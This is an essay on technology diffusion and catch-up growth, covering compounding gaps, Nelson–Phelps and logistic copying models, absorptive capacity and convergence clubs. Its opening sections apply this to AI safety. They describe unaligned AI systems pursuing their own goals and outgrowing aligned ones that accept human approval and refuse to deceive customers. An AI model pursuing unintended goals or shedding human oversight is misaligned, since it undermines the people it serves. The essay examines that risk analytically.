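# Technology diffusion and catch-up growth as limits on compounding gaps

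## How small growth gaps compound, and why copying might stop them

Technology diffusion is the spread of methods from the people who developed them to others, by any route, including trade, licences, textbooks, hired engineers and espionage. A country or firm that adopts a method already in use elsewhere can grow without inventing anything, and economists call this catch-up growth. Both terms come from the study of why some countries are rich and others poor, but they also matter more generally when one group's resources grow slightly faster than another's. The difference compounds, and given enough time the slower group holds almost none of the total. Copying works against this because those who are behind can adopt what the leader had to discover.

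### What one percentage point does

Take two groups that start with equal resources. One grows at 3% a year, the other at 2%, and neither learns anything from the other. Call the growth difference *d*; here it is 0.01 a year. With continuous compounding, the faster group is $e^{dt}$ times as large as the slower one after *t* years, so the slower group's share of the total is

$$s(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{dt}}.$$

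After 100 years *dt* equals 1, and the share is 1/(1 + 2.718), or about 27%. After 500 years it is below 1%.

| Years | Slower group (start = 1) | Faster group (start = 1) | Slower group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 50 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 38% |
| 100 | 7.4 | 20 | 27% |
| 200 | 55 | 403 | 12% |
| 300 | 403 | 8,103 | 4.7% |
| 500 | 22,026 | 3.3 million | 0.7% |

The slower group never shrinks, and it ends with about 22,000 times what it began with, which is plenty if it only wants to live well. But its share matters for things that are in fixed supply or that groups compete for, such as land, minerals, military security and influence over the future.

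The formula depends only on the growth difference multiplied by time, so a difference of 10 percentage points has the same effect over 10 years as a difference of 1 point over 100. The last row of the table is close to a thought experiment at ordinary growth rates, because a growth difference is unlikely to persist for five centuries. If growth rates and the difference between them both rose tenfold, the gap in that row would take only 50 years to develop.

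A head start helps the slower group less than one might expect. If it starts with 99% of everything and grows 1 percentage point a year more slowly, its share falls to half after about 460 years, and from there the table applies. Doubling that 99-to-1 lead would delay this by another 69 years.

Differences of this size between countries can last for decades. In *The Latecomer Advantages and Disadvantages*, the development economist Justin Yifu Lin (2016) puts Argentina's income per head at 52% of the United States level in 1950 and 35% in 2008. Argentina's income per head therefore grew about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly on average, a difference too small to notice in any single year.

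### Why the arithmetic worries people who study AI

Some AI safety researchers expect that people will one day share the world with AI systems that do not work for them. Paul Christiano, one of these researchers, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what we want it to do, and misaligned if it is not. Aligned AI acts for the people it serves and within the constraints they set, while unaligned AI pursues goals of its own that people did not intend.

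An AI that waits for a person to approve its plans is slower than one that does not, and an AI that will not deceive customers loses some sales. The loss of performance or speed from keeping an AI aligned is called the alignment tax. If the tax slows growth, people who rely on aligned AI are the slower group in the table, and starting with a large majority of the world's resources only delays the result.

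A more hopeful line of thought rests on a premise from *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano, 2019). The premise is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would win them a similar amount of influence, which they can later use however they choose. Christiano offered this as an assumption for further argument, and the commenter Wei Dai doubted that people could understand an unaligned AI's subtler strategies well enough to copy them.

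If the premise holds, a group that starts with half the resources should end with about half. But the premise only concerns which strategies exist, not how long they take to learn. A group may need twenty years to learn an equally good strategy, and the other side grows faster in the meantime. Economists have studied for decades how long this learning takes for countries, and whether the loss from the delay is fixed or keeps growing.

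### Gaps in levels and gaps in growth rates

Productivity is the output from a given amount of labour, capital and other inputs. If one factory makes 100 cars a week and another makes 90 with the same workers and machines, the second is 10% less productive. The frontier is the most productive set of methods in use, or whoever uses them. A follower is any economy, firm or AI system that uses less productive methods.

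A follower can have a gap in levels or a gap in growth rates. With a gap in levels, it stays behind by the same proportion. For example, if one factory makes 90 cars for every 100 made by another, and both improve at the same pace, that ratio never changes. With a gap in growth rates, the follower falls further behind each year. If the second factory starts at the same 90 cars but improves 1 percentage point a year more slowly, it makes 33 cars for every 100 after a century and fewer than one after five centuries.

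The alignment tax could be a gap in levels or a gap in growth rates. Suppose human review uses up a tenth of an aligned AI's output every year. This is a gap in levels, and with equal inputs the aligned side would still produce about 47% of the joint output for as long as the arrangement lasted. If the constraints instead rule out some of the research by which AI systems improve their own methods, the aligned side improves more slowly each year. The first year's loss might then be far less than a tenth, but it is a poor guide to later losses.

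This division may not hold, because a group that produces less also has less to invest. A gap that stays fixed in productivity may therefore still widen in capital. The 47% figure is based on the assumption that the capital gap does not widen.

For anyone worried about compounding, a gap in growth rates is dangerous, but a modest gap in levels is tolerable. A force that turned a growth gap into a modest level gap would remove most of the danger, even if the follower never caught up.

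### The advantage of backwardness

The idea of such a force is more than a century old. In a 1915 book on imperial Germany, the American economist Thorstein Veblen attributed the country's rapid industrial rise to the ease of borrowing techniques that others had worked out. He also treated Britain's relative slowdown as a penalty for having gone first.

Alexander Gerschenkron, an economic historian at Harvard, made the idea famous in his 1952 essay "Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective", which gave its title to a book of his collected essays ten years later. He criticised Marx's claim that the advanced industrial country shows the less developed one its own future. Gerschenkron (1962) granted that Germany in the later nineteenth century had in some sense followed England's road, but he thought this was only half the truth. He argued that backward countries often industrialised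 at a different speed and by different means because they were backward.

In Lin's summary of the mechanism, a latecomer can draw on a large backlog of innovations from advanced countries, and can install the newest equipment straight away because it has few users of older technology who would resist the change. The backlog is larger the further behind a country is, so Gerschenkron expected the most backward countries to start with a sudden spurt of manufacturing growth.

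If borrowing technology boosts a follower's growth more the further it falls behind, the boost can in principle rise until it cancels the difference in growth rates. A constant boost would only shrink that difference, and whatever remained would keep compounding.

Gerschenkron did not think that borrowing happened by itself. In *Alexander Gerschenkron*, the economist Albert Fishlow (2003) treats substitution as central to the theory: a latecomer has to find replacements for things the pioneer had, such as private capital and experienced entrepreneurs. Britain could rely largely on markets. Germany used large banks to finance its industry, and in Russia, which was further behind, the state took on much of this role. Fishlow also notes that the theory explains little about the many countries where development failed. Gerschenkron's central proposition concerned industrialisation "when launched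 at length in a backward country", so it covers the latecomers that started to industrialise, but not how many would do so.

In *Technology and Economic Development*, Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026) extend this argument with a model of firms in poorer countries, built around what they call the "technological advantage to being backward". If a country kept growing more slowly than the frontier, it would eventually fall so far behind that adopting existing methods became easier and faster, and its growth would pick up, while one that kept growing faster would run out of things to copy and slow down. In the long run, every country in the model therefore grows at the frontier's rate.

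Countries do not all end up equally rich. Poor schools, weak management, bad institutions and scarce credit slow adoption, and in the model each of these leaves a country further behind the frontier without changing its long-run growth rate. This result depends on the assumption that copying gets easier as the distance grows, which may fail for a country too far behind to use what it copies.

### Japan

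Japan after the Second World War looks much like the model. By Lin's figures, its income per head rose from 20% of the United States level in 1950 to 72% in 1980, which means Japanese incomes grew about 4.3 percentage points a year faster than American ones. From 1980 to 2008 the two countries grew at almost the same average rate, and in 2008 Japan's income per head was 73% of the United States level, still a little over a quarter below it.

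If the first period's growth difference had continued, Japan would have passed the United States before 1990 and been more than twice as rich by 2008. But its growth advantage faded as the income gap narrowed, before Japan had fully caught up.

The figures fit the theory, but they do not isolate the effect of copying. Some of Japan's growth after 1950 came from rebuilding after the war and from heavy investment. Income per head depends on how many people work and for how long, as well as on productivity. The near-constant ratio after 1980 averages over a boom and a long slump. Germany's earlier rise is also hard to attribute to copying alone, because German firms developed new ways of organising production as well as adopting British ones.

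### Two meanings of convergence

Japan is also an unusual case. Lin finds that more than 80% of countries have persistently had incomes per head of at most half the American level, and he suggests that for most of them backwardness has looked more like a disadvantage. Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes (2004) start from the facts that incomes have diverged across countries since the mid-nineteenth century and that those in the richest countries converged in the second half of the twentieth, which any theory has to explain together.

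Economists distinguish two claims about convergence. Unconditional convergence means that poorer economies grow faster on average than richer ones, whatever their other differences. Conditional convergence means that each economy approaches its own long-run path, so poorer economies grow faster only than richer ones that are otherwise similar.

Suppose two countries both have 20% of the frontier's productivity. The first has schools, firms and laws that would support 80% in the long run, while the second's would support only 20%. Under conditional convergence, the first country grows faster than the frontier for decades, and the second only keeps pace with it. A forecast based only on how poor the countries are would wrongly predict that the second would catch up too.

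The model of Acemoglu and colleagues predicts the conditional kind. The second country stays poor, which is serious for the people who live there, but it has stopped falling behind, so copying has kept the gap from compounding. Acemoglu and colleagues describe the world distribution of income since the 1950s as largely stable, with only a small increase in its spread. This is closer to fixed gaps between countries than to the runaway divergence in the table. Individual countries can still lose ground for half a century, as Argentina did.

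None of this necessarily applies to AI. A poor country that copies a better steel mill can usually run it much as the original owner does. If unaligned AI were at the frontier, aligned AI would be the follower and could use only the methods its constraints allow, and the frontier might be moving much faster than any economy has. For both kinds of follower, the question is whether copying stabilizes a widening gap.

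## How copying turns a growth gap into a fixed distance

The standard model of copying comes from Nelson and Phelps's 1966 article on education, *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*. They argued that schooling pays partly because educated people take up new methods sooner. Their evidence came from American farms. A well-educated farmer could judge the advice in farm journals, on the radio and from the Department of Agriculture, and so adopted profitable methods early. A less educated farmer, who got less out of the journals, was prudent to wait until better-educated friends had tried a method and succeeded.

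Nelson and Phelps described a whole economy this way using two quantities. *T* is the productivity the best available methods would allow, and it grows at a constant rate *g*. *A* is the productivity people achieve in practice. Later economists applied the same equations to countries, with *T* as the productivity of the leading country and *A* as that of a follower.

### From a fixed delay to a copying rate

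In the simplest version, the follower uses the methods that the frontier used $L$ years ago, where $L$ is the adoption lag. If the frontier grows at a steady rate $g$, it is ahead by a factor of $e^{gL}$. With growth of 3% a year and a lag of six years, that factor is about 1.2. The follower also grows at 3%, because it repeats the frontier's history six years late.

Nelson and Phelps were dissatisfied with a constant lag because it implies that a follower with a huge backlog of profitable methods adopts them no sooner than one that has nearly caught up. In the version they preferred, the follower absorbs a fixed fraction φ, the copying rate, of the backlog each year, where the backlog is the difference between *T* and *A*.

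The follower in their article only adopts. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, use a version in which it also makes improvements of its own, at a rate γ:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \gamma + \varphi\left(\frac{T}{A} - 1\right)$$

The left side is the follower's growth rate. A follower at the frontier has nothing to copy, so the last term is zero and the follower grows at γ. If the frontier is twice as productive as the follower, T/A − 1 equals 1, and copying adds φ to the follower's growth rate.

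### Where the gap settles

Suppose the frontier grows at 3% a year, the follower would grow at 2% on its own, and the copying rate is 5% a year. If the follower's productivity is 100 and the frontier's is 110, the follower absorbs 5% of the 10-unit gap, or 0.5 units. It grows at 2.5%, so the gap still widens. If the frontier is at 120, the follower absorbs 1 unit and grows at 3%, as fast as the frontier. If the frontier is at 150, the follower absorbs 2.5 units and grows at 4.5%, so the proportional gap narrows. The ratio of the frontier's productivity to the follower's therefore moves towards 1.2 whether it starts above or below that level.

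The general result takes two lines. The ratio T/A grows at the frontier's growth rate minus the follower's, which is

$$g - \gamma - \varphi\left(\frac{T}{A} - 1\right) = d - \varphi\left(\frac{T}{A} - 1\right),$$

where *d* = *g* − γ is the growth difference. The ratio stops changing when this expression is zero, so the steady-state gap is

$$\frac{T}{A} = 1 + \frac{d}{\varphi}.$$

With *d* at 1 percentage point and φ at 5%, this gives 1 + 1/5, or 1.2. In the next table, the two sides start level, and the table compares this path with the one they would follow without copying.

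| Years | Frontier ÷ follower, no copying | Frontier ÷ follower, copying rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.08 |
| 25 | 1.28 | 1.15 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 2.72 | 1.20 |
| 500 | 148 | 1.20 |

After a century without copying, the leader is 2.7 times as productive as the follower and still pulling away. But the two columns differ little for the first ten years, so it is hard to tell during that time whether a gap will stop growing.

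The growth difference now sets the size of the gap instead of the speed at which the gap grows. Doubling *d* to 2 points raises the leader's steady-state productivity from 1.2 to 1.4 times the follower's. A lower copying rate also widens the gap. With *d* at 1 point, the leader ends up 1.5 times as productive if the copying rate is 2% a year, and twice as productive if it is 1%. Even a rate of 0.1% eventually stops the divergence, though only once the leader is 11 times as productive. Slower copying also slows the approach to the steady state. The follower's productivity relative to the frontier covers half its remaining distance to the steady state in about 12 years when φ is 5%, and in about 63 years when φ is 0.1%.

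A follower that invents nothing can also keep pace. Its γ is zero, so *d* equals the frontier's full 3% growth rate, and the steady-state gap is 1 + 3/5, or 1.6. The follower grows at 3% a year and stays at about 63% of the frontier's productivity indefinitely. The original article covers this case, in which the long-run gap is the frontier's growth rate divided by the copying rate. Benhabib and Spiegel compare the leader to a "locomotive" that pulls all the followers along at its speed.

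The equation cannot hold for very distant followers, because it implies that a follower with a hundredth of the frontier's productivity would grow almost sixfold in a year. Benhabib and Spiegel also study a version in which methods far ahead of a follower's own are harder to adopt. In that version, a follower that copies too slowly can fall behind permanently.

### Fast growth that fades

A follower that starts well below its steady state grows faster than the leader and then slows down. With the same rates as before and a start at half the frontier's productivity, the path looks like this:

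| Years | Follower's productivity, as a share of the frontier's | Follower's growth rate | Frontier's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 7.0% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 65% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 20 | 73% | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| 30 | 78% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 82% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 83% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

Growth in this economy falls by more than half between year 0 and year 50 because there is less left to copy, even though its schools, laws and copying rate do not change. A forecaster who extended the first decade's growth would expect the economy to overtake the leader within about another 20 years.

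The standard theory of investment also predicts that poor economies grow faster, but its reason is that each extra machine adds more output where machines are scarce. The two explanations are hard to separate using growth data alone, because a country that copies technology quickly is usually also buying machines quickly.

Japan's rise in Lin's figures, from 20% of American income per head in 1950 to 72% in 1980, gives a rough check on the model. With the rates used here, a follower that starts at 20% reaches 73% after 30 years. The path is less convincing, because the modelled follower grows 22% in its first year and reaches 81% of the frontier by 2008, when Japan was still at 73%. Lin's figures are for income, not productivity, so the comparison is loose, but the model does seem to exaggerate how quickly a very backward economy can copy. Its prediction that gaps persist has wider support.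 *Technological Diffusion, Conditional Convergence, and Economic Growth* reports strong evidence of diffusion between countries alongside productivity differences that remain in the long run.

### Why copying costs less than discovering

A follower can gain from the leader's methods without taking anything away from the leader. Perilla Jimenez (2019), in *Mainstream and evolutionary views of technology, economic growth and catching up*, explains this with a laptop and an algorithm. A laptop makes one worker more productive, but any number of people can use the same algorithm at once. A country with a tenth of the leader's capital therefore has a tenth of the leader's laptops, but it could in principle use all of the leader's algorithms.

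Copying also lets a follower skip the failed experiments. Suppose a chemical company pays to try ten ways of making a plastic and finds one that works. A rival that learns which one succeeded can start with that. Even a rival that learns only that some method works no longer has to worry that the project is impossible. *Technological progress at national level* (Tankwa, Vasquez Bassat and colleagues, 2025) finds that technologies often spread faster in countries that adopt them later, and attributes this to imitation and to the risks that others have already taken.

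Economists in the evolutionary tradition, who study how firms search for new products and survive competition, think this account makes copying look too easy. According to Perilla Jimenez, they object that mainstream models assume countries master foreign technology automatically, when the hard part is assimilating it and then adapting it to local conditions. A steelmaker with the right blueprint may still have different ore and less reliable electricity. On this view, much of what the model counts as copying is a kind of local innovation. γ and φ are then not really separate, because the same engineers who could improve a method can also get a borrowed one to work.

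The force that stabilizes the gap remains, but this means a follower has to build and maintain φ. If it gave up research to rely on other people's discoveries, its copying rate might fall too.

### How methods travel

The copying rate combines all the ways a follower can learn. Imported machines are perhaps the simplest, because the method is built into the machine. A mill that buys a modern loom needs people who can run and repair it, but not people who could design one. Trade in ordinary goods also helps. Andrews (2014) notes in *Chris Tonetti*, an account of the economist Christopher Tonetti's work, that imports expose domestic firms to more sophisticated competitors, which pushes the domestic firms to imitate.

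Foreign companies bring methods when they open plants and train local staff, some of whom later leave for local firms. Licences let a follower buy the right to use a method, often with technical help. Publications such as patents, textbooks and scientific articles are cheap to obtain, but they tend to leave out the practical details that people learn on the job.

Migrants carry those details with them. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States in 1789 despite a British ban on the emigration of skilled textile workers. He built spinning machinery in Rhode Island largely from memory. Reverse engineering needs no cooperation from the leader. Soviet engineers took apart an American B-29 bomber that had landed in the Soviet Far East in 1944, and their near copy, the Tu-4, flew in 1947.

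A leader can close some of these routes more easily than others. It can refuse to sell machines or grant licences, but it cannot recall a published article, and the British ban did not stop Slater from emigrating. If a follower depends mainly on one route that the leader controls, its copying rate could drop suddenly. The model leaves this out because it treats φ as a constant.

### When followers choose how much to copy

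The follower in the Nelson–Phelps model pays nothing for what it learns. Benhabib and Spiegel point out that if anyone who waits can get know-how for free, it is unclear why anyone would pay to invent. The frontier keeps moving only if copying has some cost or inventing has some advantage.

In Barro and Sala-i-Martin's *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (1995), the leader is a country where inventing is cheap relative to copying, and the reverse is true for the follower. The follower pays for each method it copies, and the cost rises as it catches up, as it would if the follower copied the easiest methods first.

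Suppose the price of copying a method is proportional to the follower's productivity relative to the frontier, and the follower's budget would buy 2.4% growth a year at the frontier price. At half the frontier's productivity, each method costs half as much, so the same budget buys 4.8% growth. At 80%, it buys 3%. If the frontier also grows at 3%, the follower stays at 80%. Benhabib and Spiegel work through a simplified form of this model and find the same qualitative result as Nelson and Phelps: the leader pulls the follower along at a fixed distance. Copying therefore doesn't have to be free to stabilize the gap, as long as it gets cheaper the further behind the follower is.

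South Korea's record of technology transfers fits the pattern of adoption becoming more expensive as the gap narrows. Choi and Shim (2026), in *From Adoption to Innovation*, use this record to build a growth model in which a narrower gap brings higher adoption fees and smaller productivity gains from adoption. Both changes make adoption subsidies less effective. In their account, the price is also partly strategic, because the owners of a technology decide what to charge for it.

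Barro and Sala-i-Martin also find that where property rights in ideas are poorly defined, leaders have too little incentive to invent and followers have too much incentive to copy. Easy copying could then narrow the gap partly by slowing invention by the leaders, which improves the follower's relative position but may leave both sides poorer than they could have been.

Benhabib, Perla and Tonetti (2014), in *Catch-up and Fall-back through Innovation and Imitation*, let every country divide its spending between consumption, invention and copying. Invention yields the same return for every country, but copying yields more the further a country is behind the frontier. Countries below a certain threshold therefore only copy, while those above it only invent. All the countries that copy end up at the same distance from the frontier, below the threshold.

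A country that copies can still fall further behind the frontier. Suppose countries copy when their productivity is below 60% of the frontier's and invent when it is above that, and copiers settle at 45%. A country that starts at 30% copies heavily and climbs to 45%. A country that starts at 55% also copies, but it prefers to consume more now and learn at lower cost later, so it spends too little to hold its position and drifts down to 45%. Both then grow at the frontier's rate. A country that starts at 70% invents and stays at 70%.

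Tonetti told Andrews that hanging back in this way might be the best strategy for many European countries, whose incomes could stay below American ones without the gap widening. If so, a follower that loses ground for a decade or two may be moving towards a stable position it has chosen. Countries in this model care about their own consumption and not their rank, so a follower that worried about its share of world output or military power would have reason to spend more on copying than is optimal in the model.

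Benhabib, Perla and Tonetti (2016) apply similar reasoning to firms. Innovation widens the productivity gap between the best and worst firms, and diffusion narrows it. The gap can therefore persist despite a great deal of copying, as long as the best firms keep innovating.

### Does more skill mean faster copying?

Nelson and Phelps assumed that a better-educated follower copies faster. In *Cross-Country Income Differences and Technology Diffusion in a Competitive World*, Irmen (2008) shows that this need not hold when firms choose how much to invest in new methods. In Irmen's model, a country absorbs foreign knowledge as a by-product of its own firms' research, so anything that discourages research also slows copying.

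More skill makes research cheaper for a firm, because skilled people learn and adapt methods more easily. But it also makes ordinary work more productive, so the firm needs fewer hours of labour and would save less on wages by improving its methods. If a 10% rise in skill cuts labour needs by roughly 10% but the cost of research by only 5%, the firm does less research than before, assuming wages and interest rates don't change. Changes in wages and investment across the economy can also offset the benefit of skill.

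The strength of the objection depends on how households save. Irmen gets the ambiguous result when they save a fixed share of their income. When they plan their saving over the long run instead, the economy-wide effects disappear, and more skill again tends to raise both research and copying.

Parello and Venturini (2025), in *Knowledge gaps, convergence, and growth*, emphasize equipment. Followers in their model learn by investing, and foreign knowledge raises their productivity only if they are not too far behind the frontier in capital. In their global data, differences in growth relative to the United States appear only where the capital gap is below a certain size, independently of human capital and innovation. If they are right, a follower might raise its copying rate more by buying machines than building schools, though it would need the savings to pay for them.

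The dispute over skill is about how far behind the frontier a follower settles. In Irmen's model, open economies all grow at the frontier's rate in the long run, as long as their firms do some research. A closed economy has to rely on its own innovation and keeps falling further behind. Irmen's historical examples are China, isolated from the fifteenth century, and Japan, isolated until the mid-nineteenth. In a closed economy, low investment or poor institutions also reduce the growth rate, not just the income level, so the loss compounds.

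## When copying is too slow, too costly or a poor fit

A country can trade freely, invite foreign firms in and send its students abroad, and still fall further behind every year. In Nelson and Phelps's equation, this cannot happen because the boost from copying grows without limit as the follower falls behind, so at a large enough gap it always matches the difference in growth. This strong assumption implies that a country gains most from the frontier when its own methods differ most from the frontier's.

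### A ceiling on the boost

Benhabib and Spiegel compare that equation with another, the logistic version, in which the follower's growth rate is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \gamma + \varphi\left(1 - \frac{A}{T}\right).$$

This version differs from the original only in the bracket, which now divides the follower's productivity shortfall by the frontier's productivity instead of the follower's own. The bracket drops from 1 to 0.5 for a follower at half the frontier's productivity, and from 99 to 0.99 for one at a hundredth. Because the bracket now can't exceed 1, copying never adds more than φ to the follower's growth rate, however far behind it is.

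If the frontier's productivity is 100 and φ is 5% a year, a follower at 50 gains 1.25 units a year from copying. A follower at 10 has a great deal to copy but can use little of it, so it gains only 0.45 units. A follower at 90 also gains 0.45 units, because it has little left to copy.

The ratio A/T now grows at φ(1 − A/T) − *d*, so it settles at

$$\frac{A}{T} = 1 - \frac{d}{\varphi},$$

which is above zero only if φ is larger than *d*.

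If the frontier grows at 3% a year and a follower would grow at 2% on its own, *d* is 1 point. With a copying rate of 5%, the follower settles at 80% of the frontier's productivity, where copying adds 5% of the 20% shortfall, which is the 1 point it needs to keep pace. With a copying rate of 0.5%, copying can never add more than half a point, so the follower grows at 2.5% at most and keeps falling behind. The gap in growth rates approaches half a point a year, at which the follower's relative productivity halves about every 140 years.

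| Copying rate (growth difference 1 point) | Follower's long-run share of frontier productivity, original version | Logistic version |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 80% |
| 2% | 67% | 50% |
| 1.25% | 56% | 20% |
| 1% | 50% | falls towards zero |
| 0.5% | 33% | falls towards zero |

The choice of equation matters mainly for slow copiers, for which it determines whether there is a stable gap at all. A follower just above the threshold is vulnerable to even a modest drop in its copying rate. A fall from 2% to 1.25% reduces its productivity relative to the frontier from a half to a fifth.

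One country's history would not show which equation applies until very late. If a follower starts level with the leader and copies at 0.5% a year, after 50 years it is at 65% of the frontier under the original equation and 64% under the logistic one. After 500 years the figures are 33% and 4%.

### Which countries fell below the threshold

Benhabib and Spiegel therefore compared productivity growth across 84 countries from 1960 to 1995. They fitted a general equation with an adjustable exponent, which equals −1 in the Nelson–Phelps version and 1 in the logistic version. Any positive value implies a threshold. With schooling measured in 1960, the estimated exponent was 2.3 or 3.2, depending on whether the equation included a constant term, and both estimates differed from zero only at the 10% significance level. With schooling averaged over the whole period, the estimates were close to 1.2,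 but zero was within the margin of error. The results lean towards the logistic version but are not conclusive.

In their model, both γ and φ rise with education, so the threshold becomes a minimum amount of schooling. Their preferred estimate for 1960 is an average of 1.78 years among people over 25. Twenty-seven countries had less, and in 22 of them productivity did grow more slowly than in the United States over the next 35 years. Mozambique's productivity grew about 3 percentage points a year more slowly. The five exceptions were Botswana, India, Indonesia, Pakistan and Syria. Adults in Botswana averaged less than a year and a half of schooling, but productivity there grew 1.7 percentage points a year faster than in the United States.

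Many better-educated countries also fell behind, which weakens the result. In the country table of Benhabib and Spiegel's 2002 draft, 29 of the 56 followers above the threshold, or about half, had slower productivity growth than the United States, compared with four fifths of those below it. (The draft's text has 49 of the 84 countries growing faster than the United States, but the table lists only 32.) Benhabib and Spiegel also estimated the threshold from the same 35 years of growth that they checked it against, and they do not present the check as a formal test. Low schooling may also be partly a proxy for other problems, such as Mozambique's civil war from 1977 to 1992.

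Xu (2000), in *Multinational enterprises, technology diffusion, and host country productivity growth*, studied US multinationals in 40 countries from 1966 to 1994. The technology they transferred raised productivity growth in developed countries but not in less developed ones. Xu attributes the difference to a minimum level of human capital that the poorer countries had not reached. Stoellinger (2023) finds two such thresholds, which divide countries into those that innovate, those that imitate and those that stagnate.

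Countries can cross the threshold. Average schooling rose more than fivefold between 1960 and 1995 in Nepal, Togo, Iran, Ghana, Syria and the Central African Republic. Benhabib and Spiegel count only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger below the threshold in 1995, none of them with more than 15% of American productivity. The threshold had risen to 1.95 years of schooling by then, because Americans had more schooling too and, in the model, a better-educated leader innovates faster. A follower whose average schooling stayed at 1.8 years would have been above the threshold in 1960 and below it in 1995.

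### Absorptive capacity

A country further behind has more methods to copy, but it may find them harder to use. The economic historian Moses Abramovitz gave one explanation in 1986. He agreed with Gerschenkron that backward countries have the potential to grow faster than advanced ones, but he argued that this held only if they had enough of what he called social capability. By this he meant technical competence, which he thought years of education measured roughly, and the political, commercial and financial institutions that large-scale production depends on. A country with low productivity and little social capability therefore gains little from being behind.

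Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal made a similar argument about firms in 1989 and 1990. A firm's own research produces inventions, and it also trains people to recognise useful ideas from outside, understand them and apply them. They called this ability absorptive capacity. A drug company without chemists can read a rival's patent, but it cannot judge whether the compound is worth pursuing or work out why its first batch failed. This is one reason firms pay for research in fields where they could read others' results for free.

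Absorptive capacity also depends on past investment. Cohen and Levinthal warned that a firm that does not invest in a field early may be unable to build a capability there later, partly because it no longer knows enough to notice what it is missing. A follower's copying rate can therefore fall, and it may fall fastest when the frontier is moving away.

### Why some countries keep pace and others stagnate

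*R&D, Implementation and Stagnation* (Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes, 2004) turns this into a model of growth. In each industry an entrepreneur tries to bring in a method from the world frontier. Her industry jumps to the frontier if she succeeds and otherwise stays where it was. When 5% of industries succeed in a year, the country closes 5% of its average distance from the frontier. So far this is Nelson and Phelps's rule, with the success rate as the copying rate.

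But the success rate depends on skills, and entrepreneurs learn their skills at home, from local teachers in local laboratories and workplaces. Their skills therefore rise with the country's own productivity, while the skill they need rises with the frontier's. A country at half the frontier's productivity succeeds only half as often as it would at the frontier. Falling behind makes each success worth more and also makes success rarer. The two effects together give the country a growth rate of roughly

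$$\mu\left(1 - \frac{A}{T}\right),$$

where μ is the success rate it would have at the frontier. This is the logistic equation for a follower that invents nothing of its own. Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes call μ the country's competitiveness. It is higher where schools are better and where people have more reason to save and to innovate.

In this model, no follower can grow faster than μ for long. If μ exceeds the frontier's growth rate, the follower settles at a fixed distance behind the frontier. Otherwise it keeps falling further behind, and its growth rate tends to μ.

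They use the model to explain why incomes diverged after the early nineteenth century. Suppose the frontier at first grows at 1% a year and every country's μ is higher, so all keep pace. Then modern scientific research appears, a more productive way of innovating that only countries with a certain level of skill can use. Those countries adopt it, and the frontier's growth rises to, say, 2%.

A country that does not qualify carries on adapting foreign methods as before. If its μ is 4%, it slides from about 75% of the frontier's productivity to about 50% and then keeps pace again. If its μ is 1.5%, it had been keeping pace at about a third of the frontier's productivity, but now it cannot keep pace however far behind it falls, even though its schools and institutions are no worse than before. Its growth rises from 1% towards 1.5%, so its people end up richer than if nobody had invented modern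 research, but its share of the total shrinks towards zero.

The result is three groups of countries, which economists call convergence clubs. The first does research, the second adapts what the first discovers and grows just as fast from a lower starting point, and the third falls further behind both.

Which group a country joins can depend on when it acts. A country that narrowly misses the skill requirement could meet it by improving its schools straight away. If it waits, its productivity falls relative to the frontier, and the same schools produce people whose skills fall further short of what research requires. Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes call this limited time to act a window of opportunity. A country that misses it could copy all the leader's policies and institutions and still not catch up, because it would also have to make up for the fall in its relative productivity.

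Not all economists accept that such traps are permanent. Robert Lucas argued in 2000 that countries entered modern growth at different dates, so the great divergence would end once the last of them had joined. Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes reply that two centuries is a long time for a temporary divergence, and that Lucas's account doesn't explain why copying did not help the latecomers keep up in the meantime.

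The trap in their model depends on the restriction, which they acknowledge, that a lagging country cannot aim its research at an older frontier that would require less skill. In practice, followers often start with mature technology and work up, as many South Korean manufacturers did. If that route is open, fewer countries should end up in the third group than the model implies.

### What a copy costs

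A follower with all the necessary skills still has to pay for what it copies. The best-known measurement comes from a 1981 study by the economist Edwin Mansfield and his colleagues Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, summarised by Mansfield (1984) in *R&D and Innovation*. They asked firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries what it cost a competitor to legally imitate each of 48 new products. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long.

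These figures cover everything from applied research and prototypes to factory equipment and the start of marketing, as well as the cost of inventing around any patent.

At that price, a firm with the innovator's budget could copy about three products in the time and with the money the innovator spent on two. A firm with half that budget could copy only about three quarters of the innovator's products. So a follower much smaller than the leader may not be able to afford to copy everything, even though copying costs less than innovating.

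Individual products varied a good deal around this average, depending partly on how much of the innovator's spending had gone on research and on whether the product was a drug that needed regulatory approval. The average also includes the cost of both knowledge and equipment. An imitator who knew everything the innovator knew would still have to build a production line, so the discount could be much larger where a method needs no new equipment. But Mansfield studied technology that passed between firms within one country, and a follower with fewer engineers and worse suppliers would probably pay more.

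Patents usually raised the cost of imitation only modestly. The increase was less than 20% for 23 of 33 patented products, though the cost at least doubled for six. Competitors had imitated about 60% of the patented innovations within four years. The main exception was drugs, which patents protected better.

The way the cost of copying changes with distance from the frontier determines whether a positive cost prevents a stable gap. In Barro and Sala-i-Martin's model, the price of copying falls towards zero as the follower drops back, so any budget is eventually large enough to keep pace. Benhabib and Spiegel instead use a price that rises steeply near the frontier but never falls below a minimum, which gives the logistic equation again. Suppose the follower's budget would buy 5% growth a year at the minimum price, and the frontier grows at 3%. The follower settles at 40% of the frontier's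 productivity. If the budget would buy only 2.5% growth at that price, the follower cannot keep pace at any distance. Mansfield's figures make a minimum price plausible, because copying old methods also requires factories, but we cannot tell from them how high it is for a whole country.

### Why close followers have to invent

As a follower nears the frontier, copying adds less to its growth and each method tends to cost more to copy, so it needs its own inventions to keep growing quickly.

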